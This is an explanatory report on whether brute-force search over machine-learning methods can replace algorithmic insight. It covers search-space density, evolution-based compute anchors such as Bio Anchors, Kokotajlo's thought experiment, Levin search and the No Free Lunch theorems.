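# Can brute-force parallel search over methods replace algorithmic insight in machine learning?

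## What brute-force search over methods means

In machine learning, a program learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The field advances when people run existing methods on more computing power ("compute") and when they come up with better methods, such as a new network layout or training recipe. Brute-force search over methods is an attempt to use compute to find better methods. Someone has computers try a very large number of candidate methods, many at the same time, and keeps whatever scores best. The question is how far this can replace the people who think of new ideas.

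Whether compute can replace ideas matters to forecasters because it determines whether progress depends on hardware and spending or on discoveries, whose dates are much harder to predict. Analysts can extrapolate the price of compute and the budgets for it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Nobody has a comparable trend line for the arrival of new ideas.

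Misjudging how fast methods improve can spoil a forecast. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" report, which estimated when AI would transform the world, assumed that methods improve by about 30% a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later essay on how the report's assumptions fared, singles this out as a serious error and puts the real figure at 200%. Automation could also change the pace. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* weighs the speedup from AI systems that do AI research against diminishing returns as researchers use up the easy improvements.

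### Some vocabulary

Most of the models in question are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network to sort photographs into categories, a computer runs it on labelled photographs, measures how wrong its answers are (the loss) and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, over thousands of steps. The architecture is the network's layout: how many layers it has, how wide they are and what each one computes. The optimizer is the rule for turning measured errors into parameter changes. Hyperparameters are settings that someone chooses before training starts. The best known is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

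A network can do very well on the photographs it trained on and badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. To guard against it, practitioners split their data into three portions. They use the training data to adjust the parameters and the validation data to compare models or settings and choose between them. Once the choice is final, they use the test data to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new data. The test data must be separate because choosing the best of many models on one set of data is itself a way of fitting to that data. A search's selection set is the data used to choose its winner, usually the validation data.

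Researchers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, or floating point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. Counting operations separates better methods from better hardware, because a faster chip doesn't change how many operations a method needs. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the FLOP needed to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a landmark network of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. A commenter on Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* cites this result, which amounts to efficiency doubling every 16 months. Cotra had assumed a doubling every 2.5 years.

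### The five parts of a search

A candidate method is a complete proposal that somebody can try: an architecture, an optimizer, a training recipe or a whole learning algorithm. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018), a survey of automated network design, divides a search over architectures into three parts: the space of candidates, the strategy for exploring it and the way of estimating how good a candidate is. For a question about compute, it helps to consider the rule that picks the winner and the budget separately, which gives five parts: search space, proposer, trial, selection rule and budget.

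Suppose a researcher has settled the architecture of a small image classifier and now has to choose an optimizer from 1,000 variants. In *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of experiment at Google on TaskSet, their collection of 1,162 small training tasks, which included many image classifiers.

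The search space is the set of all candidates the search can express. One of the spaces Metz and colleagues used consists of settings for Adam, a popular optimizer, with eight hyperparameters: the learning rate, three other constants in the update rule, two that control how the learning rate decays, and two that penalise large parameters. Any choice of eight values within the permitted ranges is a candidate. A search of this space might return an excellent setting of Adam, but it can't return an optimizer that works on a different principle, however long it runs.

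Even modest search spaces get large quickly. *pTNAS* (2024), a paper on networks for tabular data, gives the example of a six-layer network in which each layer can take one of five widths, which makes 5^6, or 15,625, architectures. Ten values for each of Adam's eight settings would make 10^8, or a hundred million, combinations.

The proposer is whatever produces the next candidate, such as a random generator, a rule that mutates earlier candidates, a language model or a person. In our example, it is a random generator that draws 1,000 settings. No draw depends on the results of the others, so all 1,000 can run at once with enough machines. A proposer that learns from results has to wait for some of them first.

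The next step is a trial, which means training and scoring one candidate. Metz and colleagues started the network from random parameters, trained it for 10,000 steps with the candidate optimizer, and measured the loss every 200 steps on training, validation and test data. They did this from five different starting points and averaged the results, because the starting parameters affect the outcome. They then reduced the loss curve to one number, the average of the rescaled loss over the run, so that an optimizer scored better for lowering the loss quickly as well as for reaching a low final loss.

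Their tasks were deliberately small, with most networks having between ten thousand and one million parameters at a time when billions were already common. A proxy trial uses a smaller model, dataset or task in place of the real one. Researchers use proxies because full training limits how many candidates they can test. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a later survey with the same main title, covers a wider range of ways to predict an architecture's performance without fully training it, such as extrapolating the learning curve from the early part of a run.

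The selection rule here is to choose the variant with the best validation score, then report its loss on the test data. Metz and colleagues followed this rule. They mention in a footnote that trying more optimizers could therefore make the reported result worse, since the optimizer that does best on validation data may not do best on test data, but they rarely saw this happen.

Last, the budget. If a search tries n candidates, repeats each one r times and spends c FLOP on every run, the total is

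C = n × r × c.

Testing 1,000 variants on one image classifier, from five starting points each, takes 5,000 training runs. Almost all TaskSet tasks train in under an hour on an ordinary processor. At an hour a run, one machine would need about seven months, and 5,000 machines would need an hour. The total compute is the same, and parallel hardware only shortens the wait. The full experiment tested five families of optimizer settings, with 1,000 variants each, on all 1,162 tasks. With five starting points per variant, that is about 29 million runs. Searches over architectures can take far more compute per candidate. Elsken and colleagues report that Zoph and Le's 2017 search used 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks.

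### What counts as insight

Some candidates are not worth trying. Metz and colleagues point out that nobody begins a search with a learning rate of a million, because the field already has a fair idea of which values work. Insight here means knowledge that helps researchers choose candidates that are more likely to be good before trying them.

The density of a search space is the share of candidates that reach a stated standard. If 10 of the 1,000 optimizer variants reach it, the density is 1%. Ruling out 900 of the bad variants in advance would raise the density to 10%, making a random draw ten times as likely to succeed. In TaskSet, density varied greatly with the task. On some tasks about half of the optimizer settings did well, while on others fewer than 1% came close to the lowest observed loss.

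Insight can enter through the search space as well as through the proposer. Designers had noticed that good hand-made networks often repeat the same motif, so in 2018 Zoph and colleagues searched only for the motif instead of a whole network, then stacked it in a fixed pattern. Elsken and colleagues cite an estimated sevenfold speed-up over the Zoph group's previous search, with better performance. They also note that prior knowledge makes the search easier by shrinking the space, but introduces a human bias that may exclude architectures beyond what people currently know.

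Under the definition above, the knowledge can come from a theorem, a researcher's hunch or the record of earlier trials. Metz and colleagues used their training runs to build an ordered list of optimizer settings to try first on any new task. In one experiment they built the list without any recurrent network tasks and then tested it on those tasks, and in another they did the same with autoencoders. Both times, the list matched random search with roughly a tenth as many trials. The list counts as insight under the definition, even though it doesn't explain why its settings work.

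Some readers will find this sense of insight too generous, since the word ordinarily implies understanding. But the weaker sense can be measured by counting the trials saved. It also means that compute and insight aren't strict opposites. Producing that list took millions of training runs, and anyone who uses it afterwards gets better guesses without repeating those runs.

### Brute force as a matter of degree

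Strictly, brute-force search means trying every candidate. *Supplement to why AI alignment could be hard* defines it that way, with a Tic-Tac-Toe example in which every candidate model plays every other, and adds that practical machine learning uses cleverer procedures. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) recalls that researchers who had built human chess knowledge into their programs dismissed the massive search that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 as "brute force". That program searched over moves, while ordinary training searches over the values of a network's parameters. A search over methods is one level above training, because every trial includes a whole training run.

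At this level, strict enumeration is possible only for small spaces, such as the 15,625 architectures above. Adam's eight settings can vary continuously, so their combinations can't all be listed, and the natural next step is to sample them at random. This is still blind search, meaning that earlier results don't affect which candidate comes next. *Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a thesis that compares search algorithms, mainly distinguishes such non-adaptive algorithms from adaptive ones, which use the scores so far to choose later trials.

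Evolutionary search, Bayesian optimization and reinforcement learning are all forms of guided search, which adapts to earlier results. In evolutionary search, the computer keeps a population of candidates, picks one as a parent, makes a small change (such as adding a layer or altering a hyperparameter), trains the result and adds it to the population with its score. Each mutation is random, but good scorers are more likely to become parents, so new candidates tend to resemble what has already worked. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose what to try next. Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning to train one network to generate descriptions of other networks, based on how well those networks performed.

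Guidance can also come from outside the current search. The ordered list from TaskSet is non-adaptive, since it never changes in response to results, but knowledge from earlier tasks determines every entry. A language model used to propose candidates can bring in far more prior knowledge. It is trained on an enormous body of text, including research papers and code, so it can draw on a good deal of what the field has published before the first trial. It can also write a new candidate directly as a program and read the scores as they arrive.

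There is no obvious point along this range where brute force stops. A researcher who tries a few dozen ideas a year is also running a search, with very good guesses but very few trials. So for any particular success, it is more useful to ask how much came from the number of trials and how much from the quality of the guesses, including those people made when they designed the search space.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

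The weakest claim is that search can find some improvements. For example, Metz and colleagues tried their list of optimizer settings on ResNet-50, a standard image network far larger than the tasks used to create the list. After 67 trials, they found a setting that slightly outperformed the default training recipe. The setting belonged to a known family of optimizers.

A stronger claim is that search can find the major improvements, the ones that make a new class of systems possible. In a passage quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's report makes a similar distinction between steady, incremental progress from reworking architectures and learning algorithms, and "breakthrough" progress, which would bring the difficulty of training a transformative model down from "astronomically large" or "impossible". Finding a thousand better settings for Adam would establish the weaker claim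 but not the stronger one. Search can deliver a major improvement only if the search space contains it and the trials can detect it.

The third claim is that search can find the major improvements at a cost somebody can afford within the forecast period. This doesn't follow from the second claim. A list of every computer program up to some length contains every learning algorithm up to that length, including undiscovered ones. But there are 2^1000, or about 10^301, programs of just 1,000 bits, and no budget covers that many trials.

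In less extreme cases, whether a company can afford a search depends on the search's cost and how fast the company's compute budget grows. If a search would cost a thousand times what a company can spend on it today, and the company's compute spending grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic, the search becomes affordable in about five years. At OpenAI's threefold rate, it becomes affordable in a little over six. A search that costs a million times today's budget becomes affordable in about ten years at the faster rate and between twelve and thirteen at the slower one, if either company could sustain such growth for that long. Cheaper hardware would shorten these times, and competition from other uses of the same machines would lengthen them.

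## The argument that cheap compute can find the methods

To predict when a search will become affordable, forecasters need to estimate how much compute it requires, and the best-known estimates come from biology. Natural selection produced the human brain without a plan or a theory of intelligence. People who expect compute to find the methods often argue that if such a crude process could find a design for intelligence, a large enough computer search should too.

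### Two arguments from evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments from evolution. The first, the argument from problem difficulty, is that since blind evolution reached human-level intelligence, the algorithms for it can't be terribly hard to find, and engineers will probably find one by some method. The second, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, is that engineers could find one by rerunning evolution's search, mutating and selecting artificial creatures until they had applied as much selection as our ancestors went through.

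The argument from problem difficulty and the argument from evolutionary algorithms both assume that intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, meaning roughly that it didn't take extraordinary luck. To conclude that engineers can also produce intelligence, the argument from problem difficulty requires some optimism about human problem-solving. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence for this optimism has to come from somewhere other than evolution, and that anyone optimistic enough about human cleverness doesn't need the evolutionary argument at all. The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires much less cleverness but a great deal of compute. Only this second argument supports brute force, because the argument from problem difficulty could be sound even if every important method came from a person with a good idea.

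### The cost of rerunning evolution

Cotra's Bio Anchors report puts a number on the rerun. Its "evolution anchor" is one of six guesses at the compute needed to train a transformative model, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was a tiny animal whose nervous system did about as much computation as a nematode worm's, or 10^4 FLOP per second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Nervous systems appeared around 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. Multiplying these together gives

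10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom based their estimate on a count of neurons. They assume 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, then multiply by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. They estimate that simulating a billion years of these neurons in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. The lower end looks too low, because the least demanding neuron models they list need 1 to 10 FLOP per second per neuron, which would put it at about 10^34. With that correction, the total for the year ranges from about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure, to 3 × 10^51.

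### How long until someone could afford it

Take a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP as the starting point. That is well over a thousand times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times larger still. If the biggest runs grew fivefold every year, they would get there in

ln(2 × 10^14) / ln 5 ≈ 20 years.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a lower growth rate for training compute, 3.6-fold a year, from Epoch AI's data and projections. At that rate, the wait is about 26 years.

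Neither rate is likely to last that long, because most of the growth comes from spending. Shulman and Bostrom reported in 2012 that ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful, or 1.4-fold a year. If the price of compute falls at that pace, fivefold growth in compute requires spending to grow about 3.5-fold a year. If the starting run costs $500 million, a single run would cost about $1 trillion after six years, nearly 1% of the world's annual output. After twenty years, it would cost close to a million times the world's annual output. If spending stopped growing at $1 trillion, a gap of about ten orders of magnitude would remain, and cheaper hardware alone would take nearly seventy years to close it.

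Better methods would shorten the wait. Cotra assumes in her report that the evolution anchor could fall by five orders of magnitude over this century, to about 10^36 FLOP, which is still two billion times the starting run. Methods have improved much faster than she assumed, but that progress has been in training modern neural networks. A technique that reduces the compute needed to train a language model won't necessarily help with simulating a population of worms.

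### The world around the animals

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only the computation in the animals' nervous systems. Sempere objects that neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so a simulation has to compute the animal's surroundings too, just as a program learning Go needs a board to play on. Nobody knows how detailed the surroundings would have to be. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and compares that with a 6 × 10^16 FLOP-per-second supercomputer built to model only the atmosphere.

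One commenter replied that simulating the world might take less compute than simulating the brains. If neurons already use 10^25 FLOP per second, another 4 × 10^24 for the world would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, it would give every ten-metre square about 10^12 FLOP per second, roughly one good graphics card. However, the simulated world contains 10^21 worms, so the same compute divided among them is only a few thousand FLOP per second each. By the commenter's reckoning, giving every worm a graphics card would add about seven orders of magnitude.

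*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects published criticisms of the anchor and their compute estimates. A molecular simulation of the whole Earth would take an estimated 10^60 FLOP. An estimate from thermodynamics gives 10^45 FLOP, and the paper uses that approach for its own proposed upper bound.

Shulman and Bostrom think such extreme realism is unnecessary, because an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning would probably produce intelligence more efficiently than a copy of nature would. They may well be right, but Earth's history shows only that selection in a rich physical world produced intelligence once. Every shortcut that reduces the compute needed, such as replacing that world with logic puzzles, also weakens the precedent for expecting the search to succeed.

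### Observers only see the successes

The premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve is also less secure than it looks. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who wonders about the question will be living on a planet where it evolved. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts this with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably be living on a planet without it, so finding it in bats is evidence that it isn't so hard. Finding intelligence on Earth doesn't provide the same kind of evidence, because we could never have found ourselves on a planet without it.

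This greatly affects how much compute a rerun would need. If Earth was a lucky exception, simulating one Earth would almost certainly fail, and engineers would have to simulate enormous numbers of planets.

The weight of the objection depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is unsettled. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are, so our existence is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If you began with even odds between intelligence being common and its evolving on one planet in 10^1000, you would then consider the first 10^1000 times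 as likely. This would answer the objection to the evolutionary argument. But the assumption also implies that if you gave any initial probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like you, you should now be certain of it, and many people won't accept the assumption for that reason.

People who rely on self-sampling alone can still learn from the rest of the evolutionary record. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants all developed memory, complex learning and tool use on branches separate from ours. We could have been here to observe the record even if they hadn't, so those abilities were probably not very hard to evolve from the worm. But evolution may still have needed luck to produce the worm's nervous system, which all these animals inherited, or to get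 from a crow's intelligence to a human's.

The timing of evolution is also evidence of how many hard steps it took to produce us. Shulman imagines someone who has an hour to pick five locks, and whose attempt we hear about only if it succeeds. Beyond a fairly low level of difficulty, the time spent on a lock is almost no guide to how hard it was, because any lock that took too long would have ended the attempt. In successful attempts, the gaps between the hard locks tend to be similar to each other and to the gap between the last one and the end of the hour. For evolution, that final gap is the time the Earth should remain habitable, another 1.1 billion years or so. Shulman infers that our ancestors passed at most about seven hard steps, and probably no more than one since the first primates.

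So the evidence rules out many of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but it doesn't establish that it was easy. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution should still make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible. Ahuja and Schmidt list an estimate that selection effects could raise the evolution anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10^47 FLOP.

### Evolution as a guided search

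Evolution tried only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. A strand of DNA only 67 letters long has more than 10^40 possible sequences, and an animal's genome has many millions of letters. Evolution succeeded by making small changes to creatures that had survived and reproduced, so it was a guided search. That makes it a poor precedent for blind search over methods, whose prospects depend on how common good methods are.

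But evolution also guided its search badly, and an engineer could avoid most of the resulting waste. Natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so a smarter animal can easily leave fewer descendants. Much of the selection went into contests such as the one between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that had already proved lethal kept recurring.

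Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing between these. The result depends mostly on which is right. Savings of 5 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's figure to 10^36 FLOP, far beyond any current budget, while savings of 25 would reduce it to 10^16, which one graphics card could perform in a few hours. The savings come from knowing where evolution wasted effort and how to do better, which is insight as this report defines it. So the more a feasible rerun depends on these savings, the less it supports replacing insight with compute.

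### Kokotajlo's extra twelve orders of magnitude

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made the most direct case for search in 2021. He argued that if current methods lack an essential ingredient, people can find it by automated search, by a new insight or by copying the brain. A forecaster who thinks an ingredient is missing therefore can't assume that progress has to wait for a genius. When a commenter objected that evolution wasn't really brute force, Kokotajlo agreed and described it as better than random search but much worse than search by an intelligent human.

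In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) asks what people could have built if computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, so that the largest projects of 2020 used 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23. He sketches five projects, including "Crystal Nights", which is for readers who suspect that today's neural networks are missing something fundamental. Its builders create a planet-sized virtual world, fill it with simple creatures whose genomes specify body and mind, and let them evolve.

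Cotra estimates that this would take 10^41 FLOP, so the builders would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo thinks that may be achievable. They could start with large-brained land animals, which might cut the compute by one or two orders of magnitude. They could also reduce the energy that big brains need, raise the mutation rate and prevent wasteful competition over traits like antler size. They could even place monoliths in the environment that dispense food to any creature that solves a reasoning puzzle. He compares this to dog breeding, which changed wolves far faster than natural selection would have.

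Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that transformative AI would have appeared by the end of 2020 in this scenario. That figure covers all five projects and anything else people might have tried, and two of the five are mainly much larger versions of game-playing and language models that already existed. We can therefore infer little from it about whether Crystal Nights would work by itself. Compute would also have to grow fivefold a year for about twelve years to get from a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP to his budget of 10^35.

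One reviewer of the essay complained that most of its examples list the inputs without showing what they would produce. Another of the projects evolves 50,000 programs built on a giant language model for 50,000 generations. The reviewer calculated that someone could have done the same with roughly 1,600 programs and 1,600 generations for about the cost of training GPT-3. Nobody had, and the essay gave no reason to think that 1,600 was too few or 50,000 enough. Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued more for the results, and said he had hoped critics would explain why particular designs would fail.

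Another critic pointed out a trade-off between the number of trials and the size of each. Kokotajlo cites an estimate that a network the size of a human brain would need 10^30 FLOP to predict text as well as people do. A budget of 10^35 FLOP allows 100,000 such trials, which is a small number if the missing ingredient is rare. The critic also argued that if a search over only a thousand brain-sized networks succeeded, size must have supplied most of what was needed and the search only filled in details. Kokotajlo accepted this. They still disagreed about how much is missing, which can't be determined from the size of the compute budget.

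Jeff Clune's 2019 proposal for "AI-generating algorithms" is closer to a research programme. He describes most researchers as looking for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and hoping that somebody will eventually put them together. He would instead have computers learn the architectures, the learning algorithms and the training environments. The last of these bears on Sempere's objection, since the system would invent challenges to suit its current learners instead of simulating a planet. Clune cites evolution as proof that such a process can work, and notes that learned features displaced hand-designed ones in computer vision. He isn't proposing blind search. AutoML-Zero, a later Google project, tried a small part of the idea by evolving learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations.

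### What "The Bitter Lesson" claims

Sutton writes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and people often cite his essay as if it settled the question in favour of brute force. The general methods he means are search and learning, and his evidence is four cases in which they beat programs built on human knowledge. In chess, a program that relied on search beat Kasparov. In Go, search won again, combined with learning to judge positions through self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

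No computer discovered the winning method in these cases by trying large numbers of methods. People came up with hidden Markov models, the statistical models that won in speech, and with convolution, the operation central to modern vision networks. Compute made knowledge about chess or the vocal tract unnecessary, but not knowledge about how to search and learn, which Sutton advises researchers to work on.

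If hand-built chess knowledge lost to search, perhaps hand-built learning algorithms will lose to a search over learning algorithms. Sutton comes close to this when he writes that we should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover things for themselves. But he is asking people to build the meta-methods, and his four cases can't show that computers will take over that job too. Each chess game also takes little compute and has a definite result, while a trial of a learning method takes far more compute and may give a misleading score.

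### The attack on biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, rejected biology-inspired timelines in a December 2021 essay, calling them a trick that never works. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute, summarises his reasoning. Planes don't fly by flapping their wings, and telescopes differ from eyes by many orders of magnitude in almost every important way. Evolution, with its worms eating one another, is so different from scientists working in a laboratory that the compute used by one can't be used to estimate what the other will need. If pressed for a comparison, Yudkowsky would put the compute needed for training between that of evolution, which stumbles on good designs by chance, and that of a human childhood, in which a capable mind learns as much as it can from its experience. He expected new paradigms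 to move AI towards the childhood end.

This is a strong objection to treating 10^41 FLOP as a prediction, but a weaker one to treating it as a ceiling. Karnofsky (2021) had defended the report as a ceiling two weeks earlier, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. On this reading, people could do what evolution did if all else failed. But Cotra's figure leaves out two things a ceiling has to include: the compute needed to simulate the environment and an allowance for the possibility that Earth was lucky.

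Events since then have partly contradicted both sides. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, finds that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, and that progress has come from larger training runs and steady gains in efficiency, much as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive well before her central date in the 2050s, and that now looks like the better guess. By 2022, Cotra had moved her estimate to about 2040.

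Kokotajlo now bases his forecasts on how long a task AI systems can complete without help. His group, AI Futures, guesses that these systems will start to speed up their own development substantially once they can handle tasks that take a person between a few weeks and a few months. If that is right, AI systems that have already learned much of what the field knows will be looking for better methods long before anyone has enough compute to rerun evolution.

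## How many trials blind search needs

The expected cost of a blind search is simple to work out. If a share q of the candidates in a search space is good enough, every draw succeeds with probability q, and the search takes on average

1/q trials.

If one candidate in 1,000 is good enough, blind search needs 1,000 trials on average to find one. The chance of at least one success in n trials is 1 − (1 − q)^n, where q is the fraction of candidates that are good enough, so 1,000 trials would succeed about 63% of the time. A 95% chance of success takes about 3,000 trials.

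Each doubling of the number of trials therefore lets a search find methods that are half as common. If each doubling counts as one bit, a candidate with density q has a rarity of log2(1/q) bits, so one in 1,000 is about 10 bits and one in a million about 20. If compute grows fivefold a year and each trial uses the same amount of compute, a search gains log2(5), or about 2.3 bits, each year. After ten years, it could find methods about ten million times rarer.

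Insight can also be measured in bits. An insight worth k bits makes good candidates 2^k times as common among those tried, which divides the number of trials needed by 2^k. The ordered list from TaskSet matched random search with about a tenth as many trials, so it was worth 3.3 bits on those tasks. If compute grew fivefold a year, it would take about 17 months to match that saving and 13 years to match a 30-bit insight.

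The rule depends heavily on compute per trial staying constant. Researchers mostly want methods for their largest models, however, and if each trial uses a constant share of a growing compute budget, the number of trials never rises and the search gains no bits from the extra compute. The rule also assumes that good candidates can be reliably identified from their scores, which noise can prevent.

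### Size and density

The expected number of trials, 1/q, depends on the fraction q of candidates that are good enough, so a larger space doesn't necessarily need more trials. If a million of the hundred million combinations of Adam's settings are good enough, a search needs about 100 trials. The space of six-layer architectures is much smaller, with 15,625 candidates, but if only one is good enough, a search needs nearly 8,000 trials on average, even if it never tries the same one twice.

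Adding a ninth setting with ten possible values makes the Adam space ten times larger. If the new setting has no effect, the density and the expected number of trials stay the same. If only one of its ten values works, the density falls to a tenth and the search needs ten times as many trials on average.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed that random search is more efficient than grid search when only a few settings matter. In a grid search, the researcher picks a few values for every setting and tries all the combinations. Suppose only the learning rate matters among Adam's eight settings. A grid with two values for each setting takes 2^8, or 256, trials and tests just two learning rates, 128 times each. Random search with the same number of trials tests 256 different learning rates. Bergstra and Bengio found that only a few settings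 mattered on most of their datasets, but different ones mattered on different datasets, so a researcher couldn't fix the unimportant ones in advance.

The size of the search space can mislead in the same way when the candidates are the 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits. Suppose a 100-bit program solves the problem, and the computer ignores anything after the end of a complete program. Then the 2^900 strings that begin with that program also solve it, so a random string has at least a 1 in 2^100 chance of working. That chance is still tiny, but it depends on the length of the shortest solution, not on the size of the space.

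### Levin's universal search

Drawing programs at random has a practical problem, which is that many of them never stop running. In the early 1970s Leonid Levin, a computer scientist, found a way to search all programs at once without getting stuck on any of them, by giving shorter programs more time. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, describes a version that works in rounds:

1. Set a total time limit T, starting at one step.
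2. Give every program of length l bits up to 2^−l × T steps, including the time to check its output.
3. Stop if any output solves the problem.
4. Otherwise double T and start again.

A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time and a 20-bit program about a millionth. No program is the beginning of another, so the shares add up to at most the total time.

Suppose the shortest solution is 20 bits long and takes 1,000 steps to run and check. It gets its 1,000 steps once T reaches about a billion. The earlier rounds together take only about as long as the last one, so starting again each time costs little. Leaving the rounds aside, Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the bound on the total time as

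2^l × (time to run the program + time to check its answer).

This holds for every program that solves the problem, so the search is at least as fast as the best trade-off between a short program and a quick one. Nobody has to know the program in advance or understand why it works. The factor 2^l doesn't depend on the size of the instance, so if some program solves mazes efficiently, Levin's search has the same slowdown relative to that program on a small maze as on an enormous one. Computer scientists often ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, and by that standard no program can beat Levin's search on problems with easily checked answers.

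In practice, the constant determines whether the search is feasible. A 100-character program takes about 800 bits, so the constant is about 2^800, or 10^241. Schmidhuber says that constants above 2^500 make no sense in this universe.

Blind search takes even more compute for learning algorithms, because checking one means training a model with it. Suppose each check takes 10^15 FLOP, a very small training run. Kokotajlo's imaginary budget of 10^35 FLOP would then be enough to search programs up to 66 bits long, or about eight characters of text. Each additional character multiplies the compute needed by 256, which is about three and a half years of growth at fivefold a year.

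Program length depends on the programming language, though. In a language with a single instruction for "train a neural network", many useful learning algorithms are short. More generally, the searcher can replace 2^−l with any initial probability P(p) for each program p, and *The New AI* gives the resulting search time as the program's running time divided by P(p). This is the 1/q rule again, with the probability of the solution in place of the density. Whoever designs the language or chooses the probabilities can save an enormous amount of compute, but only by knowing something about which programs are likely to work.

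Hutter found a way to remove the huge multiplier. His algorithm searches for mathematical proofs that a program solves the problem within a stated time, and runs the program with the best proven time. On large enough instances, it is at most about five times slower than the fastest program with such a proof. But the time needed to find the proof, which doesn't depend on the size of the instance, grows exponentially with the proof's length, and Hutter admits that his bounds on it are tremendous. The method also needs a formal specification of the problem, so it can't be used for tasks like recognising cats in future photographs, which nobody can formally specify.

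### No free lunch

A guided search tries to succeed in fewer than 1/q trials by learning from its scores. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that it can't do so on average over all possible problems.

Their setting has a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of possible scores. A problem f assigns a score to every candidate, so there are |Y|^|X| possible problems. A search algorithm looks at the candidates tried so far, with their scores, and picks one that it hasn't tried. Let d be a particular sequence of scores from the first m trials. Then for any two algorithms a1 and a2, and for every m and d,

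Σ_f P(d | f, m, a1) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a2),

where the sum runs over all possible problems. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores therefore has the same average for every algorithm, including random search without repeats.

A case with three candidates, A, B and C, is small enough to check by hand. Each candidate scores 0 or 1, so there are eight possible problems. One algorithm always tries A and then B. Another tries A first, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0.

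| Scores of A, B, C | Fixed order finds | Adaptive order finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each possible pair of scores turns up in exactly two of the eight problems for each algorithm, so each algorithm finds at least one good candidate in six of them. The algorithms differ only in the second and third rows, and each does better in one of those rows. Adapting doesn't help because, across all eight problems, A's score carries no information about B's or C's.

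But if the problem in the second row comes up more often than the one in the third, the adaptive algorithm is better by the difference between the two probabilities. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the general rule that an algorithm's expected performance is its performance on each problem, weighted by the probability P(f) of meeting that problem. Expected performance therefore depends on how well the algorithm fits the problems that actually arise. He adds that the theorem is not a recommendation to treat all problems as equally likely.

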